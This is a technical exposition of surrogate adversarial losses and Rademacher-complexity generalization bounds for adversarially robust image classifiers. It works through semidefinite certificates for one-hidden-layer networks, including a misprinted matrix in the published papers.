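# Surrogate adversarial losses and what they guarantee about the robust generalization of neural networks

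## What is being bounded, and why is the exact worst-case loss replaced?

An attacker can often make an accurate image classifier err by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. One natural measure of a network's robustness to them is the average, over inputs, of the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. For neural networks, that largest loss is usually too hard to compute. Theorists therefore replace it with a larger quantity that they can compute, called a surrogate adversarial loss, and use its value on the training data to bound how badly the network can do on new data under attack.

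This approach began with two papers, both first posted in October 2018. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) studied networks with one hidden layer in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, and Khim and Loh (2019) studied deeper networks in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*.

### Robust loss, robust risk and the gap

An input x is a list of d numbers (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), and its correct label y is one of K classes. A classifier f turns x into K scores and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss ℓ(f(x), y), between 0 and a constant B, measures how bad that prediction is. The simplest loss is the 0–1 error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

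The adversary sees the finished network and may replace x with any x′ in the ε-ball around it. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the usual one in this literature, the ball contains every input that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. The robust loss is the worst the adversary can do at one example:

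ℓ̃(f; x, y) = max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in the ε-ball around x.

The population robust risk, R̃(f), is the average worst-case loss over the distribution that generates the data. The empirical robust risk, R̃ₙ(f), is the average worst-case loss over the n training examples. The robust generalization gap is the difference, R̃(f) − R̃ₙ(f).

This gap drew theorists' attention because it was so large. Yin and colleagues cite a ResNet, a standard image network, that reached about 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images under attack but only 47% on its test images. Its makers trained it with the adversarial training method of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), in which an attack perturbs the training images at each step and the network learns from the perturbed versions. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which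 repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported the same 47%, but accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87% (the text prints "error", evidently a slip), so the network failed mostly under attack. The paper found only a small gap on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits.

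Those figures are from 2018, but plain adversarial training still produces the gap. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 to 0.02% error under attack on the training set and measured 58.92% on the test set. Newer training methods shrink the gap considerably. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, compared eight methods on one architecture and found gaps between 2.86 and 10.36 percentage points, with test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack between 56% and 62%. The length of training also matters. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18's test accuracy under attack jumped after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell as training continued. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes this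 pattern, called robust overfitting, as closely related to the gap.

A small gap does not by itself make a network robust. Xiao and colleagues also trained a VGG-19 on unattacked images, and it misclassified every attacked image in both the training and test sets, so its gap was zero. Users care about the population robust risk, which is the robust risk on the training set plus the gap.

### From the sample to the population

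If a network is fixed in advance, its average loss on a large sample is close to its average loss over the distribution, by the law of large numbers. This argument doesn't apply to a trained network, because training uses the sample to choose the network. The standard solution is a bound that holds for every network in a class F at once, including the one training chooses. The bound is looser when F is more flexible, and Rademacher complexity is one way to measure that flexibility.

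Flip a fair coin for each training example to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1. Then look for the function in the class whose values line up best with those signs, and average over the coin flips:

ℜ(H) = (1/n) · E[ sup Σ σᵢ h(zᵢ) ], with the supremum over all h in the class H.

Two training examples are enough to see how this works. Let each loss be 0 or 1.

- If the class holds one network, its two losses are fixed numbers, their products with random signs average to zero, and the complexity is 0.
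- If it holds two networks, one right on both examples and one wrong on both, the signs (+,+) allow a value of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and for the other three sign patterns the best value is 0. The complexity is 1/4.
- If it holds a network for each of the four possible patterns of right and wrong, there is always one whose losses fall exactly where the signs are positive. The best values are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the complexity is 1/2.

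With 100 examples, the value for the two-network class drops to about 0.04. For a class that can realize every pattern of losses, it stays at 1/2 regardless of the number of examples, and performance on the sample doesn't help predict performance on other data.

Yin and colleagues apply the classical theorem to the class of robust losses, ℓ̃_F. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

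R̃(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + 2ℜ(ℓ̃_F) + 3B·√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

The population risk is thus at most the empirical risk plus a complexity term plus a confidence term. (Yin and colleagues multiply the complexity by 2B. The correct factor is 2, as Xiao and colleagues have it, and the two agree when B = 1.) The confidence term is small in practice, about 0.022 for losses between 0 and 1, 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01. Nearly all the difficulty is in the complexity term. For the class that realizes every pattern, that term equals 1, so the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

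### Margins and the ramp loss

The 0–1 error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so a tiny change in a network's weights can flip the loss, and limiting the size of the weights does not directly control complexity. Yin and colleagues instead use a loss based on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The prediction is right exactly when the margin is positive. The ramp loss φ_γ is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen threshold γ, and stays at 0 above it. For example, if the correct class scores 2.0 and two others score 1.2 and 0.5, the margin is 0.8, and the ramp loss with γ = 1 is 0.2.

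The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 error, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate. Its slope never exceeds 1/γ, so by a standard inequality the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times that of the margins. A larger γ lowers this factor, but it also penalizes more training predictions that are correct by only a small margin.

The ramp loss never increases as the margin grows, so the loss in the ball is worst where the margin is smallest. The adversary therefore only needs to minimize the margin.

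### Linear classifiers: an exact answer

For a linear classifier that problem has a one-line solution. Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and let f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with the sign as the prediction, so that y⟨w, x⟩ plays the part of the margin. Adding a perturbation u changes it by y·Σ wⱼuⱼ. Each coordinate contributes separately, and the adversary can choose each uⱼ freely between −ε and ε, so the best choice is to push every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of y·wⱼ. Each coordinate then costs ε|wⱼ|, and the smallest margin in the ball is

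y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With w = (3, −1, 2), x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and y = +1, the margin is 1.5 and ‖w‖₁ is 6. An adversary with ε = 0.1 brings the margin down to 0.9, and one with ε = 0.25 brings it to exactly zero. Khim and Loh prove the same for balls in any ℓp norm, with the dual norm ‖w‖_q (1/p + 1/q = 1) in place of ‖w‖₁.

Because the maximum has a closed form, Yin and colleagues can also bound the complexity from above and below. If the weight vectors satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at most the ordinary complexity plus εW·d^(1/q)/√n. It is at least the ordinary complexity, and at least a constant fraction of the added term. The factor d^(1/q) comes from the penalty ε‖w‖₁. A vector of Euclidean length W can have absolute weights summing to W√d, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times W. If the class limits ‖w‖₁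 instead, the factor becomes 1 and the added term no longer depends on dimension.

For at least one simple distribution, the dependence on dimension is inherent to the problem rather than an artifact of the proof technique. Schmidt and colleagues studied two Gaussian clouds of points, one per class, in a regime where a single example suffices to learn a classifier with 1% ordinary error. They proved that for robust classification at constant ε, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Photographs are not distributed this way, but the result shows that robust generalization can require more examples than ordinary generalization, whatever the training procedure.

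### One hidden layer is already enough to break this

Add one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which computes ρ(u) = max{u, 0}, and the closed form is gone. Take a network with a single input t, two hidden units and a constant in the output, whose margin for the correct class is

m(t) = 1 − ρ(t) − 2ρ(−t).

The training example sits at t = 0, where the margin is 1. Let ε = 0.3. The margin falls linearly to 0.7 at t = 0.3 and twice as fast in the other direction, to 0.4 at t = −0.3. With γ = 1, the loss as a function of t is a lopsided V with a local maximum at each end. Gradient ascent from t = 0.1 moves right and stops at t = 0.3 with a loss of 0.3, although the loss at t = −0.3 is 0.6. It could not get stuck at a lower maximum like this if the loss were concave in t, because every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum.

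The exact worst-case loss is hard to compute when hidden units enter the margin with negative weights. If all the weights were positive, the margin would be convex and easy to minimize. But in a two-class problem, the opposite label reverses every sign and makes that margin concave, so a network that is easy to analyse for one class is hard for the other. In one dimension, the adversary only has to check both ends of the allowed interval, but with many inputs and m hidden units, there can be up to 2^m combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own linear piece to search.

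Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. They found many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. Results from later attacks give some reason for caution. One of the networks that Luo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 50.67% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Its accuracy was 56.25% under ten steps of PGD and 55.45% under fifty, a difference small enough that the search might seem to have converged.

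The maximum also makes proofs harder. The usual methods bound a deep network's complexity layer by layer, with the inputs held fixed. Xiao and colleagues explain that the worst-case input depends on all the layers together, so each added layer changes the inputs at which the argument evaluates the earlier ones. The 2018 papers left a direct bound for deep networks open, and Xiao and colleagues have since proved one.

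### Two things called "surrogate"

Yin and colleagues define a surrogate adversarial loss ℓ̂ as one that can be computed efficiently and satisfies ℓ̂ ≥ ℓ̃ for every input, label and setting of the weights, where ℓ̃ is the robust loss. They add that ℓ̂ should be close to ℓ̃. This condition is necessary because a constant loss of 1 is an upper bound on every robust ramp loss and is trivial to compute, but is useless. The difference ℓ̂ − ℓ̃ is the slack.

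For the small network above, we can build a surrogate by letting the adversary pick a separate t for each hidden unit. Both units can then reach 0.3, which no single t allows, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1. The surrogate loss is 0.9 and the slack is 0.3. At ε = 0.4, this surrogate can no longer certify the example because its lower bound on the margin is −0.2, even though the true worst margin is 0.2 and no attack succeeds. Khim and Loh's tree transform extends this construction to deeper networks, while Yin and colleagues subtract from the margin a penalty that they compute by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization.

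Statisticians were already using "surrogate" to mean a convenient loss that replaces the 0–1 error. Khim and Loh use the word this way for the hinge loss, and introduce their bound on the adversary separately, as a transformation of the network. Yin and colleagues replace both the 0–1 error and the maximum over the ball in a single formula. In the small network at ε = 0.3, the robust 0–1 error is 0 because the margin stays positive throughout the ball. Replacing the 0–1 error with the ramp loss raises the figure to 0.6, and then replacing the maximum with a computable bound raises it to 0.9. Only the second step produces a surrogate adversarial loss. Xiao and colleagues also list the loss at the point found by a one-step gradient attack as a surrogate loss, although it bounds the robust loss from below, not above.

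An attack evaluates the loss at one particular point of the ball, and the maximum over the ball cannot be smaller than that. So, for the same network, example and underlying loss,

attack loss ≤ robust loss ≤ surrogate loss,

or 0.3 ≤ 0.6 ≤ 0.9 in the small network. The accuracies under attack quoted earlier are accordingly upper limits on true robust accuracy, and a surrogate supplies a lower limit. The ordering survives averaging, over the training set or over the distribution, but it does not carry over to the difference between those two averages. For the population risk it is all that the method needs. Write R̂ and R̂ₙ for the population and empirical averages of ℓ̂, and suppose that ℓ̂, like the ramp loss, lies between 0 and 1. Applying the uniform bound to ℓ̂ then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every network in the class,

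R̃(f) ≤ R̂(f) ≤ R̂ₙ(f) + 2ℜ(ℓ̂_F) + 3·√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

and the right-hand side no longer contains a maximum over perturbations that nobody can compute.

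## How does a semidefinite program bound the loss of a one-hidden-layer network?

Yin and colleagues took the main part of their surrogate from earlier work on certifying individual networks. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed how to compute an upper bound on how much any perturbation in the ε-ball can change the scores of a network with one hidden layer.

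Take two classes to begin with. Let W be the m × d matrix of hidden weights, with one row for each hidden unit, and let v be the output weights of the wrong class minus those of the correct class. Then

f(x) = vᵀρ(Wx)

is the wrong class's score minus the correct one's, which is the margin with its sign reversed. An attack succeeds if it makes f positive, so a certificate needs an upper limit on f over the ball.

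### From slopes to signs

Walk in a straight line from x to a perturbed input x′. The change in f is the slope along the way, added up. No coordinate moves by more than ε, so the slope at any point contributes at most ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives there, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Therefore

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f(x̃)‖₁, with the maximum over all x̃ in the ball.

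For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so this bound reduces to the exact formula ε‖w‖₁ from before. A network's gradient can vary, so the maximum must be taken over the whole ball. Take the one-input network of the previous section, whose margin is 1 − ρ(t) − 2ρ(−t), and put the example at t = 0.05 with ε = 0.3. The margin there is 0.95 and its slope has size 1, so an estimate from that slope alone puts the worst margin at 0.65, but the true worst margin is 0.5, at t = −0.25. The steepest slope in the ball has size 2, which gives a valid lower bound of 0.35. This is 0.15 too low because the margin rises over the first 0.05 of the way to the worst point, and only then falls with slope 2. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that defences which only flatten the slope at the training points tend to produce sharp curvature nearby, which stronger attacks exploit.

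The next step is to find the largest gradient. By the chain rule,

∇f(x̃) = A s, where A = Wᵀdiag(v).

Entry (i, j) of A is the effect of input i on f through hidden unit j when that unit is active. The entry sⱼ is the derivative of the j-th ReLU, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. The hard part is working out which patterns of active units occur in the ball. The certificate avoids this by letting each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. This covers all the patterns that occur, and usually some that no input produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that the enlarged set in such a certificate must contain every activation that some input can realize, though it may also contain others.

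Once s is free, x no longer appears in the penalty, so the same number applies to every input. This saves a lot of computation, but the penalty can overstate how much the function changes near a particular input. For example, the function ρ(x₁ − x₂) is zero throughout the ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 1), but the penalty there is still 2ε.

It remains to maximize ‖As‖₁. A sum of absolute values is the largest value of tᵀAs when each tᵢ may be +1 or −1, and substituting s = (1 + r)/2 turns the range [0, 1] into [−1, 1]. The problem becomes

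maximize ½ tᵀA(1 + r) over t in [−1, 1]ᵈ and r in [−1, 1]ᵐ,

where the 1 stands for a vector of m ones. The expression is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed, so some choice of pure signs attains the maximum. With 500 hidden units there are 2⁵⁰⁰ choices of r. Raghunathan and colleagues compare the problem to MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of splitting a graph so that as many edges as possible cross the split. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, later proved that it is hard in a strong sense (MAXSNP-hard), so that unless P = NP no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the answer for every network.

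### Relaxing the signs

MAXCUT has a famous approximation by semidefinite programming, due to Goemans and Williamson, and the same device works here. Stack the constant 1, the vector t and the vector r into one vector y of length D = 1 + d + m. The objective multiplies out to ½tᵀa + ½tᵀAr, where a holds the row sums of A (and equals Wᵀv). It contains only two sorts of product, t with the constant and t with r. So it equals ¼yᵀQy for the symmetric matrix

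```
        | 0   aᵀ   0 |
    Q = | a   0    A |
        | 0   Aᵀ   0 |
```

The factor is ¼ because a symmetric matrix counts each product twice.

Now write yᵀQy as ⟨Q, P⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of Q and P = yyᵀ. When y consists of signs, P has three properties. Its diagonal entries are all 1, it is positive semidefinite (uᵀPu ≥ 0 for every vector u, written P ⪰ 0), and it has rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition:

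f(x′) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨Q, P⟩ over all P ⪰ 0 with diag(P) ≤ 1.

Every choice of signs still gives an allowed P, so the new maximum is over a larger set and is at least as large as the old one. The result is therefore still an upper bound. The relaxation also makes the problem convex, because the objective is linear and the allowed matrices form a convex set, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local maximum as a gradient attack can.

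The price is easiest to see in terms of vectors. The allowed matrices P are exactly the tables of inner products between D vectors of length at most 1, so the relaxation replaces each sign with a vector. Two signs either agree or disagree, whereas two vectors can do something in between. Consider

f(x) = ρ(x₁ + x₂) + ρ(x₁ − x₂)

at x = 0. The largest value in the ball is 2ε, and the sign problem also gives 2ε. One part of the objective rewards r₁ and r₂ for agreeing and another part rewards them for disagreeing. Signs have to choose, but two vectors at right angles collect a share of both rewards, and the program's value is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. The same three authors used this pair of hidden units again in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), to illustrate a different program that handles any depth and is often much tighter.

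Wang and colleagues used Grothendieck's inequality to show that the relaxed maximum in this last step is at most 1.783 times the maximum over signs. The gap was much smaller on an MNIST network with 16 hidden units. The program gave 185.18 and a check of all activation patterns gave 175.24, a difference of under 6%. With 256 units, checking every pattern was infeasible. The program gave 425.04, while multiplying the norms of the two layers gave 2,697.38, and the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs was 306.98. The factor of 1.783 covers only the slack from relaxing the signs. It does not limit the slack from including activation patterns that never occur near x, as the inactive unit at (0, 1) shows.

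### A misprint in the matrix

The matrix above differs from the one in print. In Yin and colleagues' statement of the theorem, Q is

```
              | 0   0    bᵀ |
    printed = | 0   0    A  |
              | b   Aᵀ   0  |
```

where b holds the column sums of A. The all-ones vector has ended up multiplying the inputs when it should multiply the hidden units. Expanding the printed version gives ½(1 + t)ᵀAr, which lets the ReLU derivatives range over [−1, 1] and allows each input to move in one direction only.

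A single hidden unit is enough to distinguish the two. Let f(x) = ρ(x₁ − x₂), so that A is the column (1, −1), and start from x = 0. The adversary raises x₁ by ε and lowers x₂ by ε, which raises f by 2ε.

- With the rederived matrix, a = (1, −1) and ¼⟨Q, P⟩ = ½(P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₄ − P₃₄). No entry of an allowed P exceeds 1 in size, so the maximum is 2, and y = (1, 1, −1, 1) attains it. The bound is 2ε, which is exact.
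- With the printed matrix, the column sum b is 1 − 1 = 0. Only ½(P₂₄ − P₃₄) survives, its maximum is 1, and the "bound" is ε.

The printed formula therefore isn't an upper bound at all.

The error predates Yin and colleagues. Raghunathan and colleagues state the sign problem correctly but misplace the ones in the next display, where they pack it into a matrix. The conference text of *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* has the same error, and Yin and colleagues carried it into both their preprint and the version published at ICML in 2019. Wang and colleagues independently derived the program with the ones on the hidden units. When they compare it with the earlier program, they write the earlier matrix correctly without mentioning the difference. The misplacement looks like a typographical error rather than a flaw in the method, since the derivation around it is sound. However,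 the published descriptions of the experiments do not specify which matrix the code used, and the certified error reported below is valid only if it was the correct one.

### An exact case, and the dual

The absolute value f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| takes two hidden units, ρ(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₂ − x₁). From any starting point the adversary can widen the difference by 2ε, so the true rise is always 2ε. The rows of A are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the row sums vanish, and the sign problem is to maximize

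½(t₁ − t₂)(r₁ − r₂).

Each bracket is at most 2, so the maximum is 2. In the relaxed problem the brackets become differences between vectors of length at most 1. Such a difference also has length at most 2, so the value stays at 2 and the certificate is exactly 2ε. (The column sums vanish too, so the printed matrix gives the same answer. Anyone who had tested it on this function alone would have missed the error.)

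The program does well here because it accounts for how the two units interact. If both were active, their slopes would cancel. Raghunathan and colleagues compare their certificate with a cruder penalty that ignores this interaction, ε√d·‖W‖·‖v‖₂, where ‖W‖ is either the spectral norm of W (its largest singular value) or the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries). Both norms are 2 in this example, so both penalties are 4ε. The absolute value is a known difficulty for methods that control a network through its layers' norms. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) recounts a finding by Huster and colleagues that standard Lipschitz ReLU networks cannot represent it.

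Solving a semidefinite program takes time, about ten minutes for each pair of classes in the MNIST experiment. That is acceptable once, after training, but not at every training step. The way round this is the dual problem, which replaces the maximum over P with a minimum over a vector c of D numbers. Take any c with no negative entries. Then, for every allowed P,

⟨Q, P⟩ = ⟨Q − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ cᵢPᵢᵢ ≤ D · λ⁺(Q − diag(c)) + Σ cᵢ,

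where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if that is negative. The inequality holds because the diagonal entries of P are at most 1 and so add up to at most D. The best c turns it into an equality, but every c gives a valid upper bound.

For |x₁ − x₂|, D is 5 and the largest eigenvalue of Q is 2. Setting c = 0 gives 5 × 2 = 10, and a quarter of that gives a certificate of 2.5ε. Setting c = (0, 2, 2, 2, 2) lowers the largest eigenvalue to 0 but adds the sum of its entries, 8, and a quarter of that gives 2ε, the exact value.

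Raghunathan and colleagues train the network by adding a multiple of the right-hand side to the ordinary classification loss, with a separate c for each pair of classes. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the c's together. Each step requires computing only the top eigenvector of a matrix, which standard iterative methods find quickly. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so at each step they pick one class at random and update only the c's for the nine pairs that include it. The current c's certify the current network throughout training, so training can stop at any time. On MNIST, these certificates were very close to those from solving the semidefinite programs in full.

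### What the certificate achieved on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues tested five networks, each with 500 hidden units, against perturbations of up to ε = 0.1 per pixel. They trained one in the ordinary way, one with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the weights, one with a penalty on the spectral norm, one by adversarial training against PGD, and one on the dual objective. They tuned all five for low error under PGD at ε = 0.1. They then computed upper bounds on the error over the 10,000 test images, and ran PGD with five random restarts to get a lower bound.

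The network trained on the dual objective misclassified 4.2% of clean test images. Its certified error was 35%, so no attack within ε = 0.1 could make it misclassify more than 35% of the test images. PGD raised its error to 16% (the paper also gives 15%), so its true robust error lies between about 16% and 35%. The networks trained with norm penalties had more than 35% error under PGD alone.

Adversarial training gave a lower error under PGD, 11%, but the semidefinite bound for that network was too high to mean anything. The authors found the same when they exchanged networks with Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, who had developed a certificate based on linear programming at about the same time:

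| Network trained to minimize | Error under PGD | Semidefinite certified error | Linear-programming certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate was informative only for the network trained on it, so a high certified error may reflect a loose bound as much as a fragile network. The semidefinite method was not the stronger of the two, even at the time. The rival method extended to deeper networks, and a four-layer network reached a certified error of 8.4% according to the conference version of the paper (5.7% according to the preprint).

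Raghunathan and colleagues thought their network did worse than the best adversarially trained networks mostly because it had only one hidden layer. Their evidence was that their own adversarially trained network of the same size did only five points better under PGD. This reasonably explains the 16% error under PGD, but not the gap between 16% and the certified bound of 35%, which could come from attacks that PGD missed or from slack in the certificate.

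### The surrogate of Yin and colleagues

The 35% is a count over 10,000 particular images. To get a bound for unseen data, Yin and colleagues built the certificate into a loss function. Let vₖ be the output weights of class k, and write S(v) for the maximum of ⟨Q, P⟩ when Q is built from v. With several classes, the certificate applies to each wrong class k in turn, and limits the fall in the correct class's lead over k to (ε/4)·S(vₖ − v_y). Yin and colleagues replace all these penalties with a single one:

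ℓ̂(f; x, y) = φ_γ( margin at x − (ε/2) · max S(±vₖ) ),

with the maximum over all classes k and both signs. Here φ_γ is the ramp loss and the margin is the one at the unperturbed input. Their Lemma 1 says that this loss is never below the robust 0–1 error. The proof shows more, namely that it is never below the robust ramp loss, which makes it a surrogate adversarial loss in the full sense. (With either version of the matrix, reversing the sign of v doesn't change S, so the maximum over signs is harmless but unnecessary.)

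The step from the pairwise penalties to the single one splits a difference. The matrix Q depends linearly on v, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so

S(vₖ − v_y) ≤ S(vₖ) + S(−v_y) ≤ 2 · max S(±vⱼ), over all classes j,

and ε/4 becomes ε/2. With two classes whose output weights are exact opposites, nothing is lost. When the classes rely on the same hidden units in similar ways, the loss can be large, because their difference is small while each set of weights is big.

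If a network has one hidden unit h = ρ(x₁ − x₂) and scores the correct class 3h and the wrong class 2h, its margin at x = (1, 0) is 1. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can lower both h and the margin to 0.8. The pairwise certificate also gives 0.8. For this unit S(v) = 8|v|, so S(3) = 24, the single penalty is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2, and the lower bound on the margin becomes −0.2. With γ = 1, the robust ramp loss is 0.2, but the surrogate loss is 1, its maximum.

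Much of this slack comes from how the weights are written. Subtracting 2.5 from both output weights makes the scores 0.5h and −0.5h without changing any prediction or margin, but the penalty drops to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which is exact. With more than two classes, recentring can't always remove the slack, because one class with large output weights raises the penalty on every example, including those where it doesn't compete with the correct class. In return for the slack, Yin and colleagues get a single penalty for the whole network that doesn't depend on the input or its label, and their generalization proof relies on this.

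## What generalization bound follows for the semidefinite surrogate?

The penalty is a single number for each network, so only the ordinary margin in the surrogate loss varies between training examples. This let Yin and colleagues base their generalization bound on an existing theorem about networks without an adversary.

### The theorem

Write the network as f(x) = W₂ρ(W₁x), where W₁ is the m × d matrix of hidden weights and row k of W₂ holds the output weights vₖ of class k. The bound, Theorem 8 in the paper, covers every network that obeys these limits:

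- The spectral norms of W₁ and W₂ are at most s₁ and s₂.
- The absolute values of all the entries of W₁ add up to at most b₁. This sum is the entrywise ℓ1 norm, ‖W₁‖₁.
- The Euclidean lengths of the rows of W₂ add up to at most b₂.

Let pen(f) = (ε/2) · max S(±vₖ) be the penalty, and let d_max be the largest of d, m and K. Let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of the squares of every coordinate of every training input. Then, for any fixed γ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

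P(the network errs somewhere in the ball) ≤ T(f) + (1/γ) · [ 4/n^(3/2) + C + 2εb₁b₂/√n ] + 3·√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

Here T(f) is the share of training examples whose margin is at most γ + pen(f), and

C = (60 · log n · log(2d_max) / n) · s₁s₂ · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) ]^(3/2) · ‖X‖.

The left side is the population robust risk for the 0–1 error. T(f) is computed on the training set and counts an example as a failure unless the clean margin exceeds the penalty by more than γ. It is therefore somewhat stricter than the average surrogate loss, which assigns intermediate cases a loss between 0 and 1. C accounts for the effect on the clean margins of choosing the weights using the training set, and it would be the same without an adversary. The term 2εb₁b₂/√n accounts for the corresponding effect on the penalty. The term 4/n^(3/2) arises from the proof and is negligible, and the last term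 is the usual confidence term.

### The proof

The uniform bound from the first section reduces the problem to the Rademacher complexity of the surrogate losses. The contraction inequality used there removes the ramp loss at the price of a factor 1/γ. What remains is

(1/n) · E[ sup Σ σᵢ · (marginᵢ − pen(f)) ],

with the supremum over all networks in the class. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the margins and the penalty can have separate bounds.

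For the margins, Yin and colleagues use a result from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), whose proof counts how many networks are needed to approximate the whole class. In a single layer, any weight matrix of limited ℓ1 norm is a weighted average of scaled matrices that each have one nonzero entry. With m × d positions and two signs, there are only 2dm of these matrices, and an average of k of them (repeats allowed) can come within a distance proportional to 1/√k of the original layer's outputs on the training data. There are therefore at most (2dm)^k approximations. The complexity depends on the logarithm of this number, so the dimensions enter C only through a logarithm.

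The second layer magnifies an error in the first by a factor of at most s₂, and the first layer stretches the second layer's inputs by a factor of at most s₁. The middle factor of C therefore combines the products b₁s₂ and b₂s₁. It equals [ (b₁s₂)^(2/3) + (b₂s₁)^(2/3) ]^(3/2), which is between b₁s₂ + b₂s₁ and about 1.41 times that sum.

The older proof needs fixed inputs, which the robust loss does not provide. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the semidefinite surrogate as a compromise that Yin and colleagues made when they met this obstacle. The surrogate evaluates the network only at the unperturbed training inputs, so the older proof applies unchanged.

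The penalty part is shorter. Since pen(f) is the same for all examples, it comes out of the sum:

(1/n) · E[ sup pen(f) · Σ σᵢ ] ≤ (1/n) · max pen(f) · E|Σ σᵢ| ≤ max pen(f) / √n.

The last step holds because n random signs add up to a number whose average size is at most √n.

The last step is to bound the penalty. No entry of an allowed P exceeds 1 in absolute value, so by Hölder's inequality ⟨Q, P⟩ is at most the sum of the absolute entries of Q. The corrected Q contains the matrix A twice and the vector a twice. The entries of a are row sums of A, so Σ|aᵢ| is at most Σ|Aᵢⱼ|, and S is at most 4·Σ|Aᵢⱼ|. Each entry of A is a hidden weight times an output weight, and no output weight exceeds b₂ in absolute value, so Σ|Aᵢⱼ| is at most b₁b₂. The penalty is therefore at most (ε/2) · 4b₁b₂ = 2εb₁b₂, which is the term in the theorem.

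Yin and colleagues used the misprinted matrix for this calculation, which has the column sums of A where the row sums should be. Column sums obey the same inequality, so the correction doesn't change the term 2εb₁b₂/√n. The full theorem still needs the correct matrix, because the misprinted one can make T(f) too small. For the single unit ρ(x₁ − x₂), the absolute values of the entries of the correct Q add up to 8 and S is also 8, so Hölder's inequality is tight there.

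One factor does go missing. The uniform bound multiplies the complexity by 2, and the published proof drops this 2 at the end, so the steps as written give twice the bracket in the theorem. Fortunately, two of those steps are looser than they need to be:

- When the random signs add up to a negative number, the supremum favours a network with no penalty, and the penalty part contributes nothing. This happens in about half of the coin flips, so the penalty part is really half as large as the proof allows.
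- For the margins, a careful reading of Bartlett and colleagues gives, after doubling, a factor of 72·√log(2d_max²) where the theorem has 60·log(2d_max). With 784-pixel MNIST images and 500 hidden units, the factors are about 270 and 441.

So the printed theorem holds for any network of realistic size, apart from a change in the negligible term.

### A clean margin with a shifted threshold

Suppose a network has a penalty of 0.5, and let γ = 1. Three images with clean margins of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 then have surrogate losses of 0, 0.3 and 1. An ordinary ramp loss that starts to fall at a margin of 0.5 instead of 0 gives the same values. For a given network, the surrogate is just the ordinary ramp loss on clean data, shifted so that each image needs a margin larger by the penalty to get the same loss.

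Two images with the same clean margin therefore always get the same surrogate loss, even if the network is flat around one and steep around the other. The difference between the population and empirical surrogate risks reflects how clean margins differ between new images and training images, and neither risk uses attacked images.

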